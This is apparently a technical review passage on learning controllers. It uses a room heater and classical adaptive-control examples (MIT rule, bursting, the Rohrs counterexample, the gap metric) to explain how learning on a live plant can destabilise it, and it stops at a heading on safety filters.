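# Separating policy learning from live operation in learning control systems

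## Learning controllers and the systems they run

A learning control system is a machine together with a controller that revises its own behaviour using measurements from that machine. Engineers have worked on such systems since the 1950s, when high-performance aircraft began to meet flying conditions too varied for one fixed autopilot setting. They have since tried them on robots, industrial plants and building heating. A controller that learns on working equipment has to run it before learning to run it well, and every change to the controller also changes how the equipment behaves. Designers therefore often put something between the learner and the machine. Engineers have not settled what to put there, or how much learning to allow on a working machine, if any.

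### One heater, one room

An electric heater can hold a room at 21 °C through a feedback loop. A thermometer measures the air, a rule turns the reading into a heater setting, the heater warms the air, and the thermometer measures the result. The physical system under control, here the room with its heater, is the plant. The rule is the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Control engineers call it the controller, as *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) explains for readers from both fields. A plant in real use, such as an occupied room with a heating bill, is a live system.

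A timer that runs the heater from six to nine every morning uses no feedback. Engineers call this open-loop control, and it leaves the room cold on a cold day. A thermostat closes the loop by making the heat depend on the room's temperature.

To predict what a setting will do, an engineer needs a model of the plant. The usual one for a room is a single equation:

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{T_{out} - T}{RC} + \frac{b}{C}\,u$$

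Here $T$ is the room temperature, $T_{out}$ the temperature outside, $R$ the resistance of the walls to heat flow, $C$ the heat needed to warm the room by one degree, $b$ the heater's full output and $u$ the fraction of it in use. The first term is heat leaking out and the second is heat coming in. *Self-Excitation* (Radecki and Hencey, 2015) used equations of this form for a simulated office with two heated zones.

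Any such model leaves out some of the system's behaviour, and the omitted part is called unmodelled dynamics. Bacher and Madsen (2011), in *Identifying suitable models for the heat dynamics of buildings*, fitted a series of increasingly detailed models to six days of readings from a 120 m² house in Denmark. The simplest treated the building as a single heat capacity, while the most detailed had separate temperatures for the indoor air, the outer shell, the heaters, the inner walls with the furniture, and the thermometer.

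Stability is easiest to see with numbers (invented ones, in this case). Let $e$ be the gap between the room and 21 °C, measured every quarter of an hour, and let $v$ be how far the heater departs from the setting that would just hold 21 °C. Suppose the plant follows $e_{k+1} = 0.9\,e_k + 2\,v_k$ and the policy is $v_k = -K e_k$, so that a colder room gets more heat. Then

$$e_{k+1} = (0.9 - 2K)\,e_k.$$

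With $K = 0.2$, the gap halves at every step. With $K = 1$, it is multiplied by −1.1 at every step, so a room one degree too cold is 1.1 degrees too warm a quarter of an hour later, then 1.21 degrees too cold. The heater's limits would eventually cap the swings, but the temperature would never settle.

A loop is stable if a plant that starts near its target stays near it, and asymptotically stable if it also converges to the target. The standard proof uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and never rises while the loop runs. For $K = 0.2$, the squared gap works because it shrinks to a quarter at each step. Instability is growth of the signals or errors in the loop, including temporary growth large enough to do damage.

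Stability depends on both the policy and the plant. With a heater five times as strong, the otherwise harmless $K = 0.2$ again gives a factor of −1.1. Anything that changes $K$ while the heater runs, such as a learner, may make a stable loop unstable.

### Adding a learner

Adaptation means changing the policy's parameters in response to data from the plant. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the engineering use of the term to a 1957 definition of an adaptive system as one that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it. The designs that followed place an ordinary feedback loop inside a second loop. For the heater, the inner loop uses the current $K$ to set the heat from the temperature, and the outer loop changes $K$.

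The classical method, which control engineers call certainty equivalence, is to estimate the plant from its readings and then recompute the policy as if the estimates were exact. The heater's learner would fit the numbers 0.9 and 2 to the recorded temperatures and pick the $K$ that gives the response the designer wants. Other designs skip the plant estimate and adjust $K$ directly, using the difference between the room's actual temperature and the temperature that a reference model prescribes. Both approaches are attractive partly because they avoid identifying the plant by hand, which *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again* (2019) points out is tedious and takes skilled people. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, much of the field has put a stable loop first, accurate parameters second and optimal performance last.

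In reinforcement learning, the learner receives a reward after each action and changes the policy to raise the expected sum of future rewards. For the heater, the reward could be a penalty for every degree away from 21 °C plus a penalty for every kilowatt-hour. The common actor-critic methods learn two functions. The critic estimates how much future reward an action will bring, and the actor, which is the policy, shifts towards actions with high estimates. The learner does not need the heat equation, but it does need to explore, which means choosing actions to gain information rather than to get the best immediate result. In practice, this often means adding random noise to the heater setting.

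Reinforcement learning takes a lot of data. In the tutorial by Vernade and colleagues, a standard actor-critic method needed about 200,000 steps to make a simulated two-legged robot run. At one step every 15 minutes, a heater would take nearly six years to complete that many. The comparison is unfair, because warming a room is a far easier problem than running, but it gives some idea of why reinforcement learning developed in simulators. The other reason is that the nearly random actions of early training can wreck physical equipment, as Ikemoto (2025) notes in *Soft Switching Expert Policies for Controlling Systems with Uncertain Parameters*.

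### Data that the controller makes itself

Both approaches need varied data, but a good controller produces little of it. Suppose the heater has held the room at exactly 21 °C for a week. The temperature is constant, so the left side of the heat equation is zero and the rest reduces to $T - T_{out} = R\,b\,u$. The week's readings determine only the product of $R$ and $b$. They can't be used to estimate the heat capacity $C$, which determines how quickly the room responds, because $C$ has dropped out of the equation.

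Control engineers use the term persistent excitation for input that varies enough for every unknown parameter to be learned from the data. In *BuilDyn*, Koch, Krug and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of lacking it in one simulated building. Over a simulated year, two ordinary heating controllers produced only a narrow range of combinations of temperature and heat. A model trained on data from one of them correctly predicted the direction of the next temperature change in 76% of test cases, compared with 96% for the same kind of model trained on a year in which the heating was deliberately ramped up and down. The test covered only one winter day and predictions 15 minutes ahead, so the exact figures could easily change under other conditions. A model trained on data from many conventionally controlled buildings was right in only 54% of cases, so more data of the same kind did not make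 up for the lack of variation in this test.

A learner's estimate can also settle on a false value while its computed uncertainty shrinks, as happened with one estimate in Radecki and Hencey's simulation. A controller that planned ahead with the resulting model overheated one zone to warm its neighbour, and used 30% more energy than a plain thermostat. After a day of deliberately uneven heating, the estimates improved, and the same type of controller used 7.5% less energy than the thermostat.

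Deliberate excitation uses energy, reduces comfort and causes wear. Radecki and Hencey warn that a month's or even a year's energy savings are often worth much less than one broken component. Annaswamy and Fradkov recall an old name for the dilemma, "dual control", because the controller has to probe the plant and act cautiously at the same time. The dilemma is less severe for many adaptive controllers, which track their target well by learning only what the task requires, without ever finding the true parameters.

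A further difficulty, which more sensors do not remove, is that the policy chooses the actions and the actions determine the data. A thermostat heats harder on cold nights and so keeps the temperature level. Anyone who plots its records of heat against room temperature will see no relation, and might conclude that the heater does nothing. *Regression Models for Output Prediction of Thermal Dynamics in Buildings* (2016) highlights a version of this problem in water-heated rooms, where the flow of hot water and the room temperature are multiplied together in the model while the controller is running. Variation from outside the loop, such as people coming and going, can help.

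Changing the policy changes the data it collects. A heater that never lets the room exceed 22 °C produces no readings at 24 °C, so its records are a poor guide to a policy that would heat the room that far. Policy lag is the difference between the policy that collected the data and the policy now in training.

### Three speeds

The risk of learning on a live system depends heavily on three speeds, one of which is how fast the loop responds. Even a building responds at several speeds. *Design of experiments for Quick U-building method for building energy performance measurement* (2019) finds time constants ranging from a few minutes, through about an hour, to more than ten hours. To excite both the fast and slow parts of the house, Bacher and Madsen switched their heaters on and off in a pseudo-random pattern.

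Another is the speed of learning, meaning how fast the policy's parameters change. The heater's $K$ could change at every reading, every night or once a season. The last is the plant's own drift, as when insulation ages, someone moves a bookcase in front of the radiator, or a new tenant leaves the windows open.

Ideally, a controller learns much more slowly than the plant and its feedback loop respond, which is called time-scale separation, but much faster than the plant's behaviour drifts. If $K$ changes again before the room has responded to the previous change, the readings mix the effects of both. But a learner that takes a year to adjust to a new tenant is of little use. A room responds over hours and drifts over seasons, which leaves a wide range of suitable learning speeds. When a plant's behaviour changes about as fast as its loop responds, no learning speed meets both requirements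 well.

### Five ways to arrange learning and operation

The most direct arrangement is to learn in the loop. The learner sets the heat every 15 minutes and revises $K$ from each new reading. Nothing checks a revision before it takes effect, so a bad one directly affects the room's heating.

A designer can keep that learner but check each of its actions. A safety filter changes any proposed heater setting that fails its safety test, and a backup controller, such as a plain thermostat, takes over when the room nears a limit. In runtime assurance, a monitor tracks an untrusted controller during operation and overrides it when necessary. The recoverable region is the set of states from which the backup can still keep the plant safe.

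A designer can also let only part of the controller learn. An ordinary thermostat with a fixed $K$ runs the fast loop that controls the heater, and the learner only sets the target temperature, for instance between 19 and 22 °C. The learner can set a poor target within that range, but it cannot change the fast loop.

Learning can also take place away from the live system, in a simulator or on recorded data. The room runs on version 7 of the policy while version 8 trains, and replacing version 7 with version 8 is a policy release. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning robots, adds that a candidate policy needs validation before release, and that a release does not by itself switch the new policy on in any particular machine.

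The last option is to train the policy, install it and freeze its parameters. The policy still responds to every reading, so a new temperature changes the next heater setting, but it does not adapt if the plant drifts.

Real designs mix these approaches. Ikemoto trains several policies in a simulator, each for a different version of the plant, and freezes them. On the real plant, only the weights used to blend the policies would change.

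### Evidence and measures

Claims about these arrangements rest on four kinds of evidence. The first is mathematical analysis, which proves that a loop stays stable, or within limits, for every plant that meets stated assumptions. The proof does not cover other plants or anything outside its theorem. For example, Ikemoto's rule for adjusting the weights comes with a guarantee about prediction error, but Ikemoto says this does not imply a stable loop.

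In simulation, a learning controller can fail thousands of times without doing harm, but the simulated plant contains only what somebody programmed into it. Robot experiments include real friction, delay and wear, but usually involve fewer runs, with people standing by. Operating records come from live systems, where mistakes have real consequences, but there is seldom an identical plant running without the learner for comparison. Research habits also skew the evidence. Vernade and colleagues describe control researchers as expecting a formal guarantee and reinforcement learning researchers as expecting a good score on a standard benchmark, so work from one field often lacks what the other looks for first.

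"Evaluated" can also mean several things. One measure is damage or violations during learning: how often the room fell below 16 °C, say, or whether a pipe froze. Another is final performance, the comfort and energy use once learning has settled. The two can come apart completely, because standard actor-critic methods aim at a good final policy and take no account of performance on the way there. Theorists do have a running measure, regret, which adds up the shortfall against the best possible policy over the whole period of learning:

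$$\text{Regret}(N) = \sum_{t=1}^{N} \bigl(V(\pi^{*}) - V(\pi_t)\bigr)$$

Here $V$ is the expected reward, $\pi^{*}$ the best policy and $\pi_t$ the policy in use at step $t$. Because the sum adds up averages, one frozen pipe may barely change it unless the reward includes the full cost of the freeze.

The intervention rate is the share of time steps in which a filter, a backup controller or a person overrides the policy. A low rate may mean that the policy has become good or that the filter is lax. A high rate with a warm room may mean that the old thermostat is producing the result credited to the learner. Gao and colleagues make a similar point about human help, noting that less of it lowers the cost but that withholding it when the robot needs it can undermine safety. The number of releases measures how often newly learned behaviour reached the plant. A year-long trial with one release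 has tested only one handover, even if training ran for millions of steps.

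## Analysis of how learning inside the loop causes instability

A sound policy and a sound learning rule can form an unstable system when they run together on a live plant. In *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, Anderson (2005) reviewed adaptive designs that had become unstable for reasons nobody recognized at first, and concluded that practitioners had good reason to distrust the technology. The fatal crash in 1967 of an X-15 research aircraft with an adaptive autopilot had added to that distrust. Four mechanisms stand out among these failures, and a remedy for one may not fix the others.

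### Learning as fast as the plant responds

The MIT rule is one of the oldest learning rules in control. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised it around 1960 for aircraft autopilots, and in its simplest form it adjusts a single number. Take a plant whose output $y_p$ obeys

$$\ddot y_p + a\,\dot y_p + b\,y_p = k_p\,\theta\,r,$$

where $r$ is the command, $\theta$ the gain that the learner adjusts, and $k_p$ a positive constant of unknown size. Control engineers abbreviate such a plant as $k_p/(s^2+as+b)$, a transfer function, in which $s$ stands for differentiation with respect to time. The values of $s$ that make the denominator zero are the plant's poles. A pole at $p$ produces motion proportional to $e^{pt}$, so a pole with a positive real part means growth without limit.

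The designer wants the plant to behave like a reference model, which has the same equation but with a known constant $k_m$ in place of $k_p\theta$. The right gain is therefore $k_m/k_p$. With $y_m$ for the model's output and $e = y_p - y_m$ for the error, the MIT rule is gradient descent on half the squared error:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\gamma\,\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\left(\tfrac12 e^2\right) = -\gamma\,e\,\frac{\partial e}{\partial\theta}.$$

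If $\theta$ is constant, $\partial e/\partial\theta$ equals the plant's response to $k_p r$, which is $(k_p/k_m)\,y_m$. Absorbing the positive constant $k_p/k_m$ into the learning gain gives the rule $d\theta/dt = -\gamma\,e\,y_m$.

The trouble comes from the condition "if $\theta$ is constant". While the rule runs, $\theta$ keeps changing, and the output at any moment still reflects older values of it. Hold the command at a constant $R$ to see the effect. The model's output settles at $k_mR/b$, and with $g=\gamma/b$ the rule reads $d\theta/dt = -g\,k_m R\,e$. Subtracting the model's equation from the plant's gives $\ddot e + a\dot e + be = (k_p\theta - k_m)R$. Differentiating that and substituting the rule gives

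$$\dddot e + a\,\ddot e + b\,\dot e + g\,k_m k_p R^2\,e = 0.$$

The error dies out if $g\,k_mk_pR^2 < ab$ and grows if $g\,k_mk_pR^2 > ab$. This follows from the Routh–Hurwitz test, a standard check on where the roots of such an equation lie.

With $a=1$, $b=2$ and $k_m=k_p=1$, the largest safe learning gain is 2 for a command of 1 and only 0.5 for a command of 2. Doubling the command cuts the limit to a quarter because the command enters twice, through the plant and again through the update. With $g=1$, the error would disappear in a test at $R=1$, but at $R=2$ the system would produce an oscillation whose amplitude doubles about every three time units.

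Delay causes the oscillation. At a frequency of $\sqrt b$ radians per second, this plant's output lags a quarter of a cycle behind its input. The learner accumulates error, which adds another quarter cycle of delay. The correction therefore arrives half a cycle late and pushes the output further in the wrong direction.

The failures are also hard to predict from a few tests. In *Adaptive Control*, Åström (1989) mapped the stability of the MIT rule for the even simpler plant $1/(s+1)$ under a sine-wave command. The rule could be stable at one frequency and unstable at another, although a low enough learning gain made it stable throughout. Later designs often divide the update by a measure of signal size, which weakens the dependence on $R$.

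The general remedy is time-scale separation. Mareels (1986), in *Dynamics of Adaptive Control*, explains how slow adaptation lets an analyst split the problem in two: first treat $\theta$ as fixed and study the plant, then average over the plant's fast motion and study $\theta$. In the example, the averaged equation is

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\frac{g\,k_mR^2}{b}\,(k_p\theta - k_m),$$

which always converges. With $g=0.02$ and $R=1$, the learner's time constant is 100, against 2 for the plant's own response. The averaging theorems require a small learning gain, though Åström reports that averaging often gives a good approximation for large ones too.

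### Bursting

A slow learner can still go wrong if the data stop carrying information. Consider a plant $\dot y = -by + cu$ with true values $b=c=1$, both unknown to the learner. The designer wants the output to follow $\dot y = d\,(r-y)$ with $d=5$, so the policy uses the estimates $\hat b$ and $\hat c$ to compute

$$u = \frac{(\hat b - d)\,y + d\,r}{\hat c}.$$

With correct estimates, the loop has a pole at −5 and behaves as intended. Once the output has settled at a constant command, however, the readings determine only the ratio of $b$ to $c$, just as readings at a steady 21 °C could not determine the room's heat capacity. Any pair of equal estimates fits the readings perfectly, so small errors from noise can make the two estimates drift together without producing a tracking error that would correct them.

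Suppose the estimates have drifted to −0.5 each. The policy becomes $u = 11y - 10r$, and the loop obeys

$$\dot y = 10\,(y-r).$$

The pole is now at +10. If the output exactly equals the command, it stays there, so the records look normal until the end. Any deviation grows, and a deviation of 0.001 reaches 1 in 0.7 time units. The growing signals then supply the missing information, because the effects of $b$ and $c$ can be told apart when $y$ changes rapidly. The estimates return to sensible values, the loop settles, the data become uninformative and the drift starts again. Engineers call these episodes bursts. *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985), an earlier paper by Anderson, had already linked them to uninformative commands.

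A designer who knows that $c$ is positive can rule out this particular pole by forbidding negative estimates, but the drift can still be harmful. If both estimates fall towards zero, the feedback gain rises, reaching 99 when they are at 0.05. A gain that high is dangerous on any plant with dynamics that the model leaves out.

Persistent excitation has an exact definition that excludes the drift. Let $w$ be the vector of measured signals that multiply the unknown parameters, here $y$ and $u$. The signals are persistently exciting if there are positive constants $T$ and $\delta$ such that, for every time $t$,

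$$\int_t^{t+T} w(\tau)\,w(\tau)^{\mathsf T}\,d\tau \;\ge\; \delta I.$$

This condition requires every window of length $T$ to contain some signal energy in every direction of parameter space. Constant $y$ and $u$ do not meet it because all their energy lies in one direction. A sine wave is enough for two parameters, and designs with more parameters need more frequencies.

Good sensors and quiet surroundings do not remove the problem either. Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, proved that arbitrarily small disturbances can cause bursts that do not shrink with the disturbance. In the proof, Tsakalis chooses any false set of parameters and keeps the signals varied but so weak that the false and true sets predict outputs closer together than the disturbance limit. The disturbance makes up the difference, so the data fit the false parameters exactly, and any estimator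 that converges on clean data will converge to them. The signals then become large in the direction where the two sets differ most. The size of the resulting error depends on the size of the signals and on how wide a range of parameters the designer allowed. This is a worst case, with a disturbance designed to mislead the estimator, and Tsakalis does not estimate how often one would occur in a plant.

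Tsakalis simulated this construction with the plant $1/s$, for which the right feedback gain was −1. For 85 time units the command was weak, while a disturbance no larger than 0.5 acted as stabilising feedback. The estimated feedback gain moved towards +4, which suited the plant together with the disturbance but made the plant alone unstable. The disturbance then stopped, the command rose to 1 for 15 time units, and the output burst. The bursts recurred as the cycle repeated.

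There are three broad ways to suppress bursts: adding probing signals, stopping learning when the data are poor, and restricting the parameters. A dead zone is a crude version of the second, since it ignores errors below a threshold. In Tsakalis's simulation, it greatly reduced the bursts but let the tracking error reach nearly 2 during the phases when the command was only 1. Restricting the parameters worked better. An estimator that tracked the set of all parameter values consistent with the data and a known noise limit reduced the error to about 0.2. Using that set only to constrain an ordinary learner did better still, and the error went to zero whenever the disturbance was absent.

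Even the best of these did not prevent the first burst, but used information from it to prevent later ones. It also needed a reliable limit on the disturbance. If the plant drifts while the command is constant, a dead zone loses its guarantee, because the drift does not show up in the error until the command changes.

Noise is not essential to bursting. Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, reduces the phenomenon to two lines of arithmetic. The plant is $y_{t+1} = \theta_0 y_t + a + u_t$, and the learner's model omits the constant $a$. The policy $u_t = -\hat\theta_t y_t + y_0$ aims for the target $y_0$, and the learner updates its estimate by

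$$\hat\theta_{t+1} = \hat\theta_t + \gamma\,\frac{y_t\left[(\theta_0-\hat\theta_t)\,y_t + a\right]}{\alpha + y_t^2}.$$

The loop has one resting point, where the output is exactly on target and the estimate is wrong by $a/y_0$. For positive $a$ and $y_0$, that point is stable only if

$$\frac{a}{y_0} < 1 - \frac{\gamma\,y_0^2}{2(\alpha+y_0^2)}.$$

With $\alpha=\gamma=0.1$, $\theta_0=1.5$, $y_0=1$ and $a=0.9$, the loop settles with an estimate of 2.4. When $a$ is raised to 0.96, the equilibrium becomes unstable. The output still stays bounded because the omitted constant matters little when $y$ is large, so the data then move the estimate back towards 1.5. In Åström's simulations of the unstable case, the output repeatedly leaves the target and returns. Sensor noise can have a similar effect because the learner feeds it into the controller's coefficients. Åström shows that a stable first-order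 system with a randomly fluctuating coefficient makes occasional large excursions, with infinite variance once the fluctuations are strong enough.

### Unmodelled dynamics and the Rohrs counterexample

By 1980, control theorists had proved several adaptive controllers stable. The proofs assumed that the designer knew how many more poles than zeros the plant had (a zero is a value of $s$ that makes the numerator vanish). For real equipment, which always has some fast dynamics that nobody has modelled, this assumption is false. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed how much depended on it. The learner in their simulations treated the plant as first-order, while the simulated plant was

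$$\frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}.$$

The second factor adds poles at $-15\pm 2j$. They are well damped and about 15 times faster than the pole at −1, so leaving them out looks reasonable. The policy was $u = k_r r + k_y y$, starting from $k_r = 1.14$ and $k_y = -0.65$. The learner changed each gain at a rate proportional to the error times the signal multiplied by that gain. With fixed gains, the loop would have been stable until $k_y$ reached about −17.

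| Command | Disturbance added to the output | Length of run shown (s) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1*t* | none | 20 | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8*t* | none | 20 | no instability seen |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1*t* | 72 | unstable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8*t* | 560 | output seems to settle, then unstable |
| 0 | constant 3.0 | 1,120 | output seems to settle, then unstable |

Two processes produced these failures. At 16.1 radians per second the plant's output lags half a cycle behind its input, so the learner's corrections reinforced the oscillation. The learner's effective gain at that frequency rose steadily until the loop became unstable, even though the policy parameters were still well within the stable range.

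The other process occurs at any frequency. A sine-wave disturbance appears in both the measured output and the error, so the update contains the product of a sine wave with itself. This product averages half the squared amplitude, whereas it would average zero in an undisturbed loop. The learner accumulates it, so $k_y$ drifts steadily until the loop becomes unstable. Reducing the disturbance delays the instability but does not prevent it. The delay varies with the inverse square of the disturbance that remains at the output, so halving that disturbance makes the delay four times as long.

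Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982), in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, had concluded from the same kind of analysis that none of the algorithms they considered was fit for practical use, because instability would result with high probability. Their 1985 paper softened this conclusion, saying that instability was "likely" if a designer used the published algorithms unaltered. It called for work on how the adaptive systems already in use differed from the theoretical ones. In the meantime, it recommended adaptive control only where a safeguard, such as a backup controller known to be stable, could guarantee stability.

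In a commentary printed after the 1985 paper, Åström pointed out that a constant command provides enough information to determine only one parameter, but this learner was adjusting two. The gains could therefore end up anywhere along a curve, and a disturbance would push them along it until the extra poles made the loop unstable. Åström's common-sense rule was "don't fit a model to bad data". He recommended a command with enough energy at low frequencies, where the model is accurate. If the designer cannot choose the command, the system can monitor how informative it is and, when necessary, add a probing signal or switch the learning off.

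This reply explains the drift better than the original paper did, but it does not solve the problem. Rohrs and colleagues had already noted that excitation alone guarantees only some tolerance of modelling error and disturbance, and that this tolerance may be extremely small. They also observed that their destabilising 16.1-radian sine wave passes the usual test for persistent excitation, so a signal can pass the test and still do harm if its energy is at the wrong frequency. An operator can choose commands that avoid such frequencies but cannot control the disturbances.

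Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985), in *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation*, made the idea of a wrong frequency precise. For a learner with one parameter, let $\varphi_k$ be the strength of the signal at frequency $\omega_k$ and $H$ the transfer function from a parameter error to the tracking error. Sufficiently slow learning is stable if

$$\sum_k |\varphi_k|^2\,\mathrm{Re}\,H(j\omega_k) > 0,$$

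and unstable if the sum is negative. Frequencies at which $H$ lags by less than a quarter of a cycle contribute positive terms. Those with a lag between a quarter and three quarters contribute negative ones. If too much of the energy is at the negative frequencies, the parameters drift away however low the learning gain and however persistent the excitation. Time-scale separation therefore removes the MIT rule's fast oscillation but not this slow drift. A filter that suppresses the bad frequencies helps, provided the designer knows roughly where they are. The criterion applies only near a particular operating solution, and it assumes that the loop is stable to begin with.

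In an example from Åström, a small change in command frequency made learning unstable. The true plant was $16/((s+1)(s+16))$, the learner's model was $1/(s+1)$, and the learner adjusted a single gain whose correct value was 1. It used a variant of the MIT rule that multiplies the error by the command instead of the model's output. With a perfect model, this variant is stable at any learning gain, so it would look better than the original rule in a comparison under ideal conditions. When the model lacked the plant's second pole, the variant settled at a gain of 21.5 for a command at 3.9 radians per second and was unstable at 4.1. The original rule settled at 1.059 and 1.066 for the same two commands.

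The Rohrs counterexample shows that the stability proofs of the time did not cover realistic plants, and that small modelling errors could make algorithms with such proofs fail. Anderson describes it as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms, but it does not show that every adaptive controller will fail, because the failures depended on commands with too little low-frequency variation, energy at frequencies where the model was wrong, and a learner that never stopped adjusting.

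### A model that is good only under the old controller

An engineer can avoid continuous learning by using iterative identification and control. The controller stays fixed while the plant runs. The engineer then fits a model to the records, designs a better controller for that model, installs it and repeats the cycle. The policy never changes during data collection, so neither the MIT rule's oscillation nor a drifting gain can occur.

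It can fail all the same, because the accuracy of a model depends on the controller in use. Compare two plants,

$$P_1 = \frac{1}{s+1}, \qquad P_2 = \frac{1}{(s+1)(0.1s+1)},$$

each under a controller that multiplies the tracking error by a gain $K$. At $K=1$, the loop with $P_1$ has a pole at −2, and the loop with $P_2$ has poles at about −2.3 and −8.7. After a step in the command, both outputs rise to 0.5, and they never differ by more than about 0.06 on the way. In noisy records, $P_1$ would be an excellent model of a plant that is really $P_2$.

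At $K=100$, the model $P_1$ predicts a pole at −101 and a fast, smooth response. The real loop satisfies

$$s^2 + 11s + 1010 = 0,$$

with a natural frequency of about 32 radians per second and a damping ratio of 0.17. (At a ratio of 1 or more, a second-order loop settles without overshoot, and at 0 it oscillates forever.) After a step, the output overshoots by almost 60% and rings. Give the plant one more lag of the same size, which would also be hard to detect at $K=1$, and the loop is unstable for any gain above about 24.

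Systems that behave very differently without feedback can also behave almost identically with it. Without feedback, $1/(s+1)$ is stable and $1/(s-1)$ is unstable, yet at $K=100$ their closed-loop poles are at −101 and −99. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a model is accurate without specifying the controller. Anderson argues that because identification is valid only for a restricted range of controllers, some of the changes that an adaptive algorithm recommends may introduce instability. Waiting longer between changes and collecting more of the same data may not prevent this, which is a concern for any design that releases new policies only rarely.

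The remedy is to limit how far the controller moves in one step. The gap metric measures how different two systems are as parts of a feedback loop, on a scale from 0 to 1. For two constant gains it is

$$\delta(K,K') = \frac{|K'-K|}{\sqrt{(1+K^2)(1+K'^2)}}.$$

The existing loop has a stability margin on the same scale. For a plant $P$ and a constant gain $K$, it is the smallest value over all frequencies of

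$$\frac{|1+P(j\omega)K|}{\sqrt{(1+|P(j\omega)|^2)(1+K^2)}}.$$

A theorem then guarantees that the new loop is stable if the new controller is closer to the old one than the existing margin. For $P_2$ at $K=1$, the margin is about 0.67, so the theorem guarantees stability for a move to $K=2$, a step of 0.32, but not for a direct move to $K=100$, a step of 0.70. The test is cautious, because the direct move would also leave $P_2$ stable, though barely damped.

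The windsurfing method turns the same idea into a procedure. Beginners learn to windsurf in light winds and move to stronger ones as their skill improves. Similarly, the engineer starts with a slow controller and raises the target bandwidth in small steps, checking after each one that the loop still behaves as the model predicts. When the two diverge, the engineer fits a new model to data collected under the present controller, which excites the frequencies that have begun to matter, and then continues raising the bandwidth. The process stops when no new model supports a further increase.

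Certification depends on the real plant's margin, which the engineer has to estimate from noisy measurements of the running loop. Calculating the margin from the model would reintroduce the error that the test is supposed to catch. Certification also covers only the stability of the new loop once it is in place, so the changeover could still cause a damaging jolt.

### Boundedness and the size of transients

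The classical theorems have a standard form. As Mareels sets it out, all signals in the adaptive system remain bounded, and the control objective is eventually met. That is a remarkable result for a plant with unknown parameters, but it leaves the size of the bound open. A case simple enough to solve by hand shows how large it can be. Let the plant be $\dot y = ay + u$ with an unknown positive $a$, so that it runs away if left alone. The policy is $u = -ky$, and the learner raises $k$ as long as there is any error, by $\dot k = \gamma y^2$. Starting from $k=0$ and $y=y_0$, dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives

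$$y^2 = y_0^2 + \frac{2ak - k^2}{\gamma}.$$

For every $a$ and every starting point, $k$ settles slightly above $2a$ and $y$ goes to zero, so the theorem is true. But $y$ first peaks at $\sqrt{y_0^2 + a^2/\gamma}$. With $a=1$ and $\gamma=0.0001$, a starting deviation of 0.01 grows to 100 before it dies away. A machine that breaks at a deviation of 10 would fail before the error vanished.

Slower learning makes this transient worse, the opposite of what happens with the MIT rule. The plant is unstable at first, so the longer the learner takes to find a stabilising gain, the larger the output grows. The advice to learn slowly applies only when a fixed controller already keeps the loop stable.

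Mareels notes that measurement noise or even rounding errors in a computer can cause unacceptably large, though formally bounded, deviations. This happens because convergence in the classical results is not uniform, meaning that no single rate holds for all starting times. Averages hide such deviations. An error that is zero except for a one-second burst of height 20 every hundred seconds has a root-mean-square value of only 2. Persistent excitation restores uniform convergence when the model's structure is correct.

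In the more recent *Revisiting Model Reference Adaptive Control*, Shahab and Miller point out that bounded signals do not imply a bounded gain, meaning a fixed limit on how much the loop can amplify its inputs. For one common learning rule, they prove a more detailed bound that includes a decaying term, assuming that the true parameters lie in a known bounded set and that the designer knows the sign of the plant's high-frequency gain. An engineer can compare such a bound with a machine's limits only if the bound's constants are known and not too large.

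### What carries over to neural-network policies

The theorems and simulations above concern controllers with a few adjustable parameters, mostly on linear plants. A reinforcement learner may adjust millions of weights in a neural network, so most of the formulas do not apply, though some of the reasoning does.

The dependence of a model on the old controller carries over most directly to neural networks, because it comes from the data. If two plants produce indistinguishable records under the current policy but behave differently under the next one, no learner can tell from those records which plant it has. This applies whether a network represents a model of the plant or a critic. The general idea of keeping policy changes small also carries over, but the stability certificate does not. A limit on how much a network's weights or average outputs may change is not a gap-metric margin and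 does not prove that the new loop is stable.

The information problem behind bursting carries over for the same reason, and exploration noise helps only if it excites the right parts of the plant's behaviour. The full cycle of drift, burst and recovery may not carry over. Drift is plausible because a large network's weights can move in many directions without affecting the fit. But we cannot infer from the two-parameter analysis whether disturbances tend to push real networks towards destabilising policies, or whether the resulting burst would then correct them.

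The case for the other two mechanisms rests largely on analogy. Any learner that updates its policy before the plant has responded to the previous update creates a second feedback loop with a delay, as the MIT rule does. But actor-critic methods often train on stored data from many past policies and rescale their gradients, and the limit $ab$ has no counterpart for them. Many reinforcement learners also have no explicit plant model that could omit dynamics. Their policies can still fail to account for a delay or a fast vibration that their measurements do not reveal, and this is probably harmful. However, the Rohrs analysis depends on a specific update, which sums the product of error and signal over time, and it does not prove anything about other updates.

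There is some evidence that the Rohrs instability survives a change of learning scheme. Altın and Barton, in *Rohrs' Example Revisited*, studied a controller for repetitive tasks, such as a robot arm that traces the same path over and over. It starts each trial with parameters learned from the previous ones. The update at each point along the path is

$$\theta_k(t) = \theta_{k-1}(t) + \Gamma\,\Omega_k(t)\,e_k(t),$$

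where $k$ counts the trials, $\Omega_k$ holds the measured signals and $\Gamma$ sets the learning rate. A sum over trials has replaced the integral over time. If mains hum or a repeated command produces the same error in every trial, the sum grows in proportion to the number of trials, and Altın and Barton prove that this part of the learner has infinite gain, as in the original example. They support the step from there to instability of the whole loop with heuristic arguments and simulations, and they found the lack of robustness to be worse in certain cases than for learning during operation. Åström's account of gains drifting along a curve did not transfer so easily, because the parameters here are whole functions of time. Theirs is still a model-based adaptive controller, much closer to the one Rohrs and colleagues studied than to a neural network trained on rewards.

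## Analysis of filters and backup controllers that check each action

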